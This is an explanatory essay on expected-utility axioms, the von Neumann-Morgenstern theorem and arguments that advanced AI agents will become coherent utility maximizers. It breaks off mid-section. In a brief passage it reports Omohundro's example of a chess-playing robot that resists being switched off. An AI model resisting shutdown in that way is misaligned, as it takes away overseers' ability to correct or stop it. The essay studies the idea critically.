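# Expected-utility axioms as a definition of rational agency, and coherence arguments about AI agents

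## The axioms, the theorem and the claim about AI agents

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Each possible result gets a number, its utility, which is higher the more the chooser wants that result. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Economists use the theory to model what people do, philosophers use it to work out what people ought to do, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict what advanced AI agents will do.

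Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the theory to a gambling problem that Blaise Pascal wrote about to Pierre Fermat: how to divide the stakes when players break off a game early. Pascal proposed paying each player the average of what he stood to win, weighted by the chances. This works poorly as general advice about money, because it rates a dollar in hand and an even chance of two dollars as equally good, even for someone who needs the dollar for supper. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should instead average the satisfaction that wealth brings, since each extra coin matters less to the rich than to the poor. That requires putting numbers on satisfaction, and it is far from clear that anyone can find those numbers by introspection.

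In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between pairs of options. They proved that if those preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, one can assign numbers called utilities to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

### Outcomes, lotteries and dominated strategies

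An outcome is a way things can turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B is a lottery, usually written 0.7A + 0.3B, where the plus sign only joins the two possibilities. An outcome that is sure to happen also counts as a lottery, with probability 1, and the prize in a lottery can be another lottery.

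The axioms concern a single relation between lotteries, weak preference, where A ≽ B means that A is at least as preferred as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when each is at least as preferred as the other. If neither is at least as preferred as the other, the agent has a preferential gap between A and B. Indifference and a gap can look alike, but slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds £100 to the salary, whereas someone with a gap between a teaching post in Lisbon and a research post in Leeds may well still prefer neither after the raise.

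Philosophers disagree about what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats it as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats it as a disposition to choose, because he wants to predict what AI systems will do and doesn't need a view about their minds. The axioms have the same form under both definitions, but an axiom that seems obvious when applied to choices may seem much less obvious when applied to judgements.

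A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), gives the example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange. Her strategy is dominated however many apples an orange is worth to her, because if she hadn't traded she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges.

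A money pump is a series of trades, each permitted by the agent's preferences, that ends in a sure loss by the agent's own standards. The standard example, which goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, involves taxis. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky wrote for, describes a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each ride to a city they prefer. After three rides, the traveller is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer.

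### The four axioms

Below, A, B and C are any lotteries, and p and q are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The versions of independence and continuity are the ones Bales uses.

1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Faced with Lisbon and Leeds, the job-seeker either prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other. The axiom excludes preferential gaps.

2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.

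3. Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C. Suppose you would rather visit a friend by train than by bus, but there is some chance that the friend will cancel and you will stay at home. You have to book now. Staying at home would be the same evening whichever ticket you held (assume a full refund), so the chance of it should make no difference, and you should still book the train.

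4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are a p and a q such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. However bad C is, a small enough risk of it is worth running for the sake of A, and however good A is, a large enough risk of C is not.

Continuity is the axiom that sounds wrong at first. Let A be ten dollars, B nothing, and C death. Many people say they wouldn't risk their life for ten dollars at any odds. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though a car might hit them.

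There are two background assumptions. The agent must have preferences over every mixture of the lotteries, including those nobody will ever offer it. It must also treat a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, it must treat a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a prize as a 25% chance of the prize.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

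Take a finite set of outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, and let u be a function that assigns a real number to each. If a lottery L gives O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

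If a utility function u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Preferences that some u represents in this way are coherent.

One direction of the theorem is easy to check. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. Its ranking is complete because any two numbers can be compared, and transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because mixing C into both A and B multiplies their expected utilities by the same positive p and adds the same amount, (1 − p)EU(C), to each, which cannot reverse the ranking. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a high number and a low one gets as close to either as you like if you shift the weights far enough. An agent that breaks even one of the axioms therefore has no utility function whose expected value matches its ranking.

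The other direction takes more work, because it has to produce numbers where there were only comparisons. Fishburn, in *Expected utility*, outlines a proof whose core is the construction of a scale. In simplified form it runs like this:

1. Take the best outcome and the worst one. Give the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. (If the agent is indifferent among all outcomes, any constant function will do.)

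2. Take some outcome B in between and compare it with mixtures of best and worst. By independence, the agent always prefers the mixture with the larger chance of the best outcome. By continuity and completeness, there is a point at which the mixture is neither better nor worse than B, and the agent is indifferent. The chance of the best outcome at that point is u(B).

3. Now take any lottery and swap each prize for the mixture of best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent to the swap.

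4. After the swaps only two final prizes remain, best and worst. The total chance of the best one is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers larger chances of the best outcome, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

In the encyclopedia's holiday example, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, Bangkok has utility ¾. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4, and the two scales would be as interchangeable as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Researchers measuring people's utilities ask for the same comparison and call it a standard gamble.

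Other changes to the utilities can change which option the agent should choose, even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella case. The chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying an umbrella and staying dry has 5, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore carry information about what the agent wants, and preferences among lotteries reveal them.

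None of this requires the agent to do any arithmetic. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who funds every option that saves a life for less than $500,000 and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000 a life. He behaves as if he had set the price of a life somewhere between those two figures, though he may never have let himself think of a number. Bales likewise takes the claim about AI to be that advanced systems will act *as if* they maximized expected utility, whatever is going on inside them.

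Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem removes the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities. The agent chooses among acts whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world. If it would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize, it thereby counts rain as more probable. If its preferences among acts satisfy Savage's longer list of axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function, and the agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from both.

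### Three readings of the axioms

The theorem is mathematical, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a view about what the axioms are for. There are three main views. On the definition reading, the axioms define what it is to be a rational agent, or to have preferences at all. On the measurement reading, they are the conditions under which choices fix a numerical scale of utility. On the prescription reading, they are requirements that an agent's preferences ought to meet.

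An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like the traveller in the taxis, has a different fault under each of the three readings.

If the axioms define rational agency, the traveller is not a rational agent. On the stricter version, where the axioms define preference itself, whatever steers the traveller from city to city isn't a set of preferences. These are classifications, not criticisms, and the way to contest them is to argue about the concept. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity on conceptual grounds. He holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so if a rational preference is a judgement about what is better, rational preferences cannot form a circle.

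On the measurement reading, the utilities of an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot be measured, because no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). This is at least as much a problem for the person doing the measuring as for the agent. An economist might respond by collecting more choices or describing the options more finely. The failure does not imply anything about what the agent should do.

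If the axioms are read as a prescription, the agent ought to change its preferences. Buchak states the norm without mentioning utilities: "one ought to have preferences that accord with the axioms." The norm doesn't specify which preference to change. Yudkowsky counts six ways to rank three pizza toppings without ties, and any of them would remove the cycle. Unlike a definition, a prescription also needs a reason, and the usual one is the money pump, in which the agent spends money to end up where it began.

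These are easy to confuse because the same four axioms appear in all of them. None of them is a prediction. People who ought to change their preferences often don't, and we can define rational agency without knowing whether anyone will ever build a rational agent. Buchak also lists a descriptive use of decision theory, in which psychologists ask whether people behave as the theory describes. A forecast about AI agents belongs with that use, and it needs a premise about how AI agents will come to be.

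### The coherence argument

Omohundro supplied such a premise. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is to represent their goals as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the reasoning in brief. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximized expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing it values in return. In markets and in evolution, competition gradually removes such weaknesses, but only those that some rival is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would look for every vulnerability it might have and remove each one unless the fix took too many resources, so in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of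 economics.

He illustrates his practical worry with a chess-playing robot, which will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, simply because it can't play chess while it is off.

Yudkowsky's version relies less on self-improvement. In the account on Arbital, almost any strong and general optimization can remove incoherence. The programmers may notice that their system is wasting money on taxis, training may reinforce whatever wastes less, or the system may spot the loss itself. Yudkowsky also draws a more guarded conclusion, that humans will be unable to name in advance a specific way in which a sufficiently optimized agent will be incoherent, because the agent could remove any lapse that humans could foresee.

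Bales, who credits both men, states the argument as explicit premises. The version below includes the theorem, the intermediate conclusions and the question that each premise raises.

1. For any agent that violates one of the four axioms, there is a series of trades that would lead it into a guaranteed loss, and so into a dominated strategy. (Bales calls this premise Exploitability.) Is this true of every axiom, completeness included, and do the "coherence theorems" that Yudkowsky appeals to prove it?

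2. Advanced AI agents will not be exploitable in this way. (Avoidance.) The thought is that developers will put a great deal of work into making these systems competent, and that exploitability gets in the way of competence. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's forecast, raises the obvious question: the theorem does not by itself imply that anything will drive an AI to become an expected utility maximizer, so what will, and how far? Present-day language models offer one place to look for evidence. And if the pressure turns out to be resistible, developers have to decide whether to resist it.

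3. So advanced AI agents will satisfy the four axioms. This follows from 1 and 2.

4. Any agent that satisfies the four axioms behaves as if it maximized the expectation of one utility function. This is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and nobody disputes the proof. What someone might dispute is whether it applies. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* restricts such arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Does a given AI system have preferences of that kind, and can an observer find out what they are?

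5. So advanced AI agents will be coherent. This follows from 3 and 4.

6. Knowing that advanced AI agents will be coherent helps people to predict what they will do. (Informativeness.) The argument is valid without this premise, but Bales includes it because there is little point in a model of AI behaviour that yields no useful predictions. Omohundro needs it as well, since his robot has to do more than rank its options consistently: it has to fight for its power supply. Does having a utility function make that any more likely, or would some utility function fit whatever the robot did?

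## Using the axioms to define a rational agent

The axioms can serve as a definition of a rational agent in two ways. In the stipulative form, a writer calls an agent "rational" when its preferences satisfy the axioms, and then studies such agents. In the interpretive form, an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour, and making sense of behaviour partly means showing that it is roughly what expected utility theory would recommend. Unlike a stipulation, which can be pointless but not false, the interpretive form is a theory of what beliefs and desires are, so it can be false.

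### Stipulating what "rational" means

The stipulative form is common in economics and in theoretical work on AI. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a clear example. His agent exchanges actions and observations with its environment, one of each per time step. A history h is the record of everything exchanged so far, ha is that history followed by the action a, and hao is the same again with the observation o added. The agent has a probability ρ(o | ha) for each observation that might come next, a utility u(h) for every history, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later utility count for less. The values of histories and actions are then

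v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) of any action a)

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao).

This works like looking ahead in chess. The agent values an action by averaging over the environment's possible responses. It values each response by assuming that it will choose its best action next, and so on into the future. Hibbard defines the rational agent as the one that always takes the action with the highest v(ha).

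Hibbard's rational agent maximizes expected utility because he defined it that way. This is a legitimate approach, since he wants to find out how a very capable AI might do harm before anyone can build one, and he can already study an agent defined by equations. But his proofs about that agent apply to a real system only to the extent that the system resembles it.

Hibbard also argues that two of the axioms are more than stipulations, because an agent needs them to choose at all. Without completeness, it may have no way to decide between two actions. Without transitivity, its preferences among three actions may form a cycle, so none is best. He doesn't think continuity and independence are necessary in this sense. An agent that violates continuity may find no probability at which it is indifferent between two options, but it doesn't need one to choose an action. Independence concerns lotteries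 that share an outcome. If outcomes are entire histories, two actions never share one, because each history records which action the agent took.

The claim about completeness and transitivity is too strong. When two actions have equal value, Hibbard lets the AI flip a coin, and an AI with a preferential gap between two actions could do the same. It would have no most preferred action, but it could still act. Whether it would do badly over a series of such choices is a separate question. A cycle of preferences, which violates transitivity, does leave the agent without a best option if all three options are available at once. But the traveller in the taxi example compares only two cities at a time and can always choose between them.

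Some intransitive preferences still leave a best option when every option is available. Suppose you are indifferent between one and two spoonfuls of sugar in your coffee, and between two and three, because you can't taste the difference. But you can taste the difference between one and three, and you prefer one. These preferences violate transitivity, but you can still choose one spoonful, since you like it at least as much as two or three.

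Hibbard adds that completeness and transitivity are enough if one is willing to derive preferences among lotteries from preferences among outcomes, by choosing a utility function that matches the ranking of outcomes and taking its expected value. This is correct, but many utility functions match the same ranking, and they can lead to different choices, as the umbrella case showed. The ranking also doesn't force an agent to take expected values. The agent could instead rank every lottery by its worst possible outcome. Its preferences would be complete and transitive, and it could always choose, but it would violate independence. If it preferred the train to the bus, it would become indifferent between them as soon as both carried the same small risk of a night stranded at the station. An agent that can choose is therefore not necessarily coherent, and a designer who wants a coherent one has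 to build in continuity and independence.

### Beliefs and desires as whatever makes sense of behaviour

The interpretive form grew out of the philosopher Frank Ramsey's attempt, in 1926, to measure how strongly people believe things. Buchak recounts that he wanted to do this because the prevailing view was that degrees of belief had no place in a philosophical theory unless behaviour could reveal them. Suppose someone wants a prize, doesn't care how a coin lands, and is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails. Ramsey infers that they believe to degree ½ that the coin will land heads. This inference only works if the person acts on their beliefs and desires as the theory describes, so Ramsey assumed the axioms and used them to find out what people believe and want.

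By 1929, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey had replaced this psychological reading of probability. He now treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, the philosopher Richard Bradley complains that decision theorists have rarely distinguished between justifying claims about rational belief and measuring belief, and he holds Ramsey partly responsible.

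Donald Davidson, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), considered the harder case of a speaker whose language the interpreter doesn't understand. The interpreter can't start with detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs, and so has to work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. Davidson took decision theory as a model because it recovers beliefs and desires together from preferences.

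Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind, and asks what would settle Karl's beliefs and desires. One of the constraints he proposes is the Rationalization Principle. If Karl's arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Preferably, the movement he makes should have the highest expected utility of all the alternatives. Lewis regards decision theory as a tidy statement of platitudes about belief, desire and choice, so he doesn't think this adds technical theory to everyday psychology. He would like to say that anyone who has beliefs and desires conforms to these principles by definition, more or less, but he doesn't insist on it.

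If only perfect conformity to the axioms made people intelligible, nobody would be, since people violate expected utility theory all the time. Buchak suggests that interpreters look at a person's preferences as a whole, find the closest set that satisfies the axioms, and infer the person's beliefs and desires from that set. For example, if someone usually gets up at seven to go running but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, we say that they prefer to run in the morning and sometimes fail to do what they prefer, not that their desires are inconsistent. But this method makes it hard to describe someone whose desires really are inconsistent, because the closest consistent set always leaves the inconsistency out. One of Buchak's remedies is to allow that a person can be of two minds, with some preferences clustering around one consistent set and some around another.

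Applied to AI, the interpretive form implies that if a system has beliefs and desires, its preferences come close to satisfying the axioms. This is too weak to establish the coherence argument's intermediate conclusion that advanced AI agents will satisfy all four axioms. The system might have no beliefs and desires in this sense. If its behaviour were erratic enough, someone who followed Lewis would conclude that it had none, not that it had irrational ones. Even if it did have beliefs and desires, its preferences could still violate the axioms in some cases.

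### What a utility function refers to

Yudkowsky's hospital administrator acts as if he had put a price on a life, but this leaves open whether he really values lives at that price. Buchak separates two issues that bear on this question. The first is whether preferences define an agent's utilities or only help us discover them. The second is whether utilities are psychologically real or only a convenient summary.

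Non-constructivist realists, as Buchak calls them, think that we discover utilities. They would say that the administrator has a valuation, that his decisions are evidence of it, and that he could have the same valuation and fail to act on it. Functionalists agree that the valuation is real, but think that having it consists at least partly in being disposed to fund some treatments and reject others. Formalists think there is no valuation and the price is shorthand for a list of decisions.

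These views differ in what they can explain or predict. Buchak (2009) reviews José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in which he argues that if a utility function merely measures preferences, and choices reveal those preferences, the function can't explain what causes an agent's choices or restrict what the agent may choose in a new situation, and is of limited use for prediction. He also argues that no single version of decision theory can guide agents, assess them and explain them all at once. Buchak finds this mostly convincing, but is less convinced by his further claim that no version can do even one of these things.

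Bermúdez's complaint matters for predicting what an AI will do. If an agent is coherent, we can use its choices among some lotteries to predict its choices among other lotteries over the same outcomes. But if its utility function only summarizes those choices, we can't use it to predict choices about outcomes they never involved.

The norm of maximizing expected utility can also be read in more than one way. The narrow-scope norm requires an agent to maximize the expectation of the utility function it has. The wide-scope norm requires an agent to have preferences that maximize the expectation of some utility function. Only the wide-scope norm is equivalent to satisfying the axioms. Buchak adapts an example from Savage in which a man buying a car will pay $200 extra for one with a radio, but wouldn't pay $200 to have a radio installed in a car that came without one. Suppose he in fact wants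 the $200 more than the radio. Under the narrow-scope norm, he should refuse the radio at the dealer's. Under the wide-scope norm, he could either refuse it or keep his preference for buying it and change his other preferences to fit, by coming to want a radio more than the $200.

A formalist can only make sense of the wide-scope norm. The narrow-scope norm applies to people who fail to maximize their utility function, and for a formalist such people have no utility function. For a non-constructivist realist, the wide-scope norm is too lenient, because an agent could satisfy it by maximizing the expectation of a utility function that isn't its own.

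The prediction that AI agents will be coherent is wide-scope in the same way. If the prediction is true, some utility function will fit each agent's preferences, but it may not be the one the agent's developers had in mind.

### Whether the representation is true of the agent

An agent that satisfies the axioms has preferences that some utility function represents, but the philosophers Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that this doesn't tell us what the agent wants. Their paper *Rejecting Representationalism*, published in 2011 as *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, discusses theorems like Savage's, which yield a probability function as well as a utility function. They point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is no such thing. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility,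 and that he then acquires all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem still yields the same probabilities and utilities for him, which no longer match what he believes and desires.

Inferring what an agent believes and wants from the representation requires a further assumption, which Meacham and Weisberg argue will be either unjustified or uninteresting. The assumption could be an empirical claim that real people satisfy the axioms and that the functions describe what they believe and want, but the evidence is against this. People will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people reliably violated independence. The claim that people *approximately* satisfy the axioms is easier to defend, but rival theories such as cumulative prospect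 theory approximate human choices better.

A more cautious version of the claim is that the functions would describe the beliefs and desires of anyone whose preferences did satisfy the axioms. This is the version that matters for predictions about coherent AI. There is no evidence against it, because nobody has met such a person, but Meacham and Weisberg note that there is no evidence for it either. They compare it to the claim that a perfect utilitarian would be free of bodily desires. That may be true, but a perfect utilitarian might instead have bodily desires and an indomitable will, or be close friends with every sentient being. An AI agent that satisfied the axioms would be just as unfamiliar to us, and we couldn't learn from the axioms alone how it had come to satisfy them.

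The alternative is to make the assumption true by definition, by defining an agent's "utilities" as the numbers that the theorem yields. But people violate the axioms, so under this definition they have no utilities. The advice to maximize expected utility also becomes useless, because anyone who has utilities already follows it and it doesn't apply to anyone else.

Meacham and Weisberg find the same gap in arguments about what agents ought to do. Even if our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, this shows at most that some utility function ought to represent us, not that we ought to maximize our own. In their example, Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of aged whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He violates none of the axioms as long as his behaviour matches that of some puritan who maximizes expected utility.

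One could instead claim only that agents ought to act *as if* they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this just repeats the premise that agents' preferences ought to satisfy the axioms. Bales's prediction about AI is also an "as if" claim, so it isn't refuted by the fact that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility without actually doing so. But the reply does show that the theorem adds little to his argument. Once we know that an AI agent will satisfy the four axioms, learning that it will act as if it maximized expected utility gives us a more convenient description of its preferences but no new facts about the agent.

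### Alternative representations, and some replies

Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that the preferences of an expected utility maximizer also fit an agent whose degrees of belief aren't probabilities. A formula from Meacham and Weisberg can be used to build one. For any probability p below 1, let

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

Something impossible then gets a degree of belief of −1, a fair coin's landing heads gets 0, something with a probability of 0.9 gets 8, and certainty gets infinity. These numbers break every rule of probability, but they are in the same order as the probabilities, and the formula p = 1 − 1/(f + 2) converts them back.

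The walker with the umbrella thought the chance of rain was 60%. A second walker might believe in rain to degree 0.5 and in a dry day to degree −⅓, and weight each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), where f is the degree of belief, instead of by f. This gives the same weights as the first walker's, 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for a dry day. The two walkers will make the same choice in every case, but only the first maximizes expected utility relative to their beliefs.

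As Meacham and Weisberg present his view, Zynda thinks the two representations describe the same state of mind on different scales. On this view, the only real features of someone's beliefs are those that all the representations share, which are comparisons such as "rain is more likely than not". Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. It makes sense to say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another is, and such differences help to explain how long people deliberate. Edward Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, proposes an account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. Without such an account, he says, it isn't clear what the ordinary representation means either.

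The philosopher David Christensen tried to close the gap by proposing that if you are more confident of rain than of snow, you ought to prefer a prize if it rains to the same prize if it snows. This norm rules out a Holmes whose beliefs are unconnected to his preferences. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that the second walker also obeys it, because f preserves order.

Followers of Lewis and Davidson have a more radical reply, which is that there is no gap to close if having certain beliefs and desires just *is* being an agent that decision theory represents as having them. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, grant that on this view the representation theorems could establish what an agent believes and wants. But they argue that the project still fails, because existing decision theories will leave the interpreter with several incompatible interpretations,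 a method that doesn't work on ordinary agents, or a need for information that physical facts can't supply.

Lewis would probably have said that the representation was never meant to identify an agent's beliefs and desires by itself. Under his Principle of Charity, the interpreter should ascribe to Karl the beliefs that we might have formed given his evidence, which would make it hard to attribute Moriarty's beliefs to Holmes. But the interpreter should also assume that Karl's desires grow out of basic values approximately like ours, after allowing for his training. That assumption is reasonable for a neighbour, but whether an AI's basic values are like ours may be what we want to find out.

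Buchak replies to the empirical part of the case. She thinks that to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, whether or not one succeeds. If people's choices are too far from expected utility theory for them to be aiming at it, perhaps some other theory describes both what rationality requires and what people aim at. We could then keep the idea that we find out what people want by assuming they are roughly rational, but not the four axioms as the definition of "rational".

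### Two meanings of "rational"

If the axioms define rationality, a quick argument about AI suggests itself:

1. Rational agents maximize expected utility.
2. Advanced AI agents will be rational.
3. So advanced AI agents will maximize expected utility.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are both credible only if "rational" means something different in each. The theorem guarantees the first premise, at least in the "as if" sense, when "rational" means satisfying the axioms. The second is plausible when "rational" means competent across a wide range of tasks, since developers are trying to build competent systems, and a system that kept failing at its tasks would hardly count as advanced.

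The problem is clear when "rational" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means satisfying the axioms, the second premise is that advanced AI agents will satisfy the axioms, which is what the argument was supposed to show. If it means competent, the first premise is that competent agents act as if they maximized expected utility. That isn't true by definition, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about competence.

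Satisfying the axioms is not enough to make an agent competent. An agent that is indifferent among all outcomes satisfies all four but has no reason to do anything in particular. Jones also satisfies them, even though he pours away the drink he wants.

Humans are a test of whether a capable agent must satisfy the axioms. They reliably violate independence, and experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggest that they habitually violate transitivity too. Yet they run hospitals and build AI systems. Buchak takes people's general success as a reason to look harder at whether expected utility theory is the right norm. Someone could answer that people succeed in spite of their violations, and that a much more competent system would have got rid of them. That may be right, but it depends on how much violations harm an agent and what removes them, which a definition doesn't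 settle.

The first two premises of Bales's version of the coherence argument, Exploitability and Avoidance, make this claim. With those premises, the argument doesn't need the word "rational". An argument that goes straight from the theorem to a forecast omits them.

Competence also comes in degrees, while an agent either satisfies an axiom or doesn't. If each improvement to an AI system removed the violation that most harmed its performance, the system would become steadily more competent, but at each stage it might still have violations that barely affected its performance.

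## Using the axioms to measure an agent's utilities

By the early 1940s, when von Neumann and Morgenstern were working on their theorem, few economists still believed in maximizing expected utility. According to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, most had accepted Bernoulli's theory between the 1870s and the 1910s, though with reservations. They then turned against it because they came to doubt that anyone could measure utility beyond ranking options.

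The doubters, known as ordinalists, included the economist Vilfredo Pareto. They held that people's choices are the only secure evidence of their utilities. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we can infer that tea has the most utility for you and milk the least. But these choices fit utilities of 3, 2 and 1 just as well as 100, 0 and −8, an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

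This is a serious problem for expected utility theory because, as in the umbrella case, two sets of utilities can rank outcomes in the same order but differ on which option has the higher expected utility. Suppose you can have coffee for certain or toss a coin for tea or milk. The two options have the same expected utility under the first set of numbers, but the coin toss has a higher one under the second. If both sets are equally correct, there is no fact about which option has the higher expected utility.

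We can choose the zero and the unit of a utility scale arbitrarily, as with temperature. But once we set tea at 1 and coffee at 0, some fact about you has to determine whether milk is at −1 or −7. A scale on which everything is fixed except the zero and the unit is called an interval scale. The ordinalists thought that utility had only an ordinal scale, which fixes only the order.

The coin toss solves this problem, as Ramsey found in 1926 and von Neumann later rediscovered. Whether you would rather have coffee or toss the coin is a preference like any other, and the ordinalists accepted that people have preferences. If you would rather toss the coin, coffee must be less than halfway up the scale from milk to tea. We can find exactly where it is by changing the odds.

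### The standard gamble

Suppose an agent ranks four outcomes in the order best, B, C, worst. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a ranking exists. We can set u(best) = 1 and u(worst) = 0, since this only fixes the unit and zero of the utility scale.

Now offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives it either the best outcome or the worst, and vary the chance of the best. Suppose the agent takes the gamble when that chance is 90%, takes B when it is 50%, and is indifferent at 70%. Then

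u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

As in the proof of the theorem, this step relies on independence to ensure that there is only one switching point, and on continuity and completeness to ensure that the agent is indifferent at that point. If the same procedure gives an indifference point of 40% for C, then u(C) = 0.4.

So far the agent has had no opportunity to contradict these numbers. To test them, we can use them to predict a new choice, between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, so the agent should prefer it to B. The same prediction follows from the axioms without any mention of utility:

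1. The agent finds C exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best outcome (and otherwise the worst). By independence, it doesn't mind if we swap one for the other inside the lottery.

2. After the swap, it has a 60% chance of the best outcome, plus a 40% chance of a 40% chance of it. By the background assumption about lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, it treats this as a simple 76% chance.

3. By independence again, a 76% chance of the best outcome is better than a 70% chance.

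4. The agent finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance. So, by transitivity, it prefers the lottery to B.

If the agent chooses B and hasn't made a mistake, at least one of these assumptions is false for the agent, and 0.7 and 0.4 are not its utilities.

The reference outcomes don't have to be the best and the worst. Suppose the agent prefers a new outcome D to the outcome originally ranked best. If it is indifferent between the old best for certain and a gamble with equal chances of D and the old worst, then 1 = 0.5 × u(D) + 0.5 × 0, so u(D) = 2. If it is indifferent between the old worst for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the old best and a new outcome E, then 0 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × u(E), so u(E) = −1.

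This method assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. That might seem circular as an answer to the ordinalists, who argued that maximizing expected utility makes no sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that we always have to measure unobservable quantities by assuming something about how they relate to observable ones. The assumption can also turn out to be false, and we would know it was if the agent chose B in the last test.

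### What goes wrong when an axiom fails

Suppose an agent values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0, and B at 0.49. When it evaluates a gamble between two outcomes, it gives the better one a weight of p², where p is that outcome's probability, and the worse one a weight of 1 − p². It therefore values a 70% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, at 0.7² = 0.49, which makes it indifferent between that gamble and B. The standard gamble takes the 70% probability as B's utility, so it gives u(B) = 0.7 instead of 0.49. If the agent values C at 0.16, the standard gamble gives 0.4.

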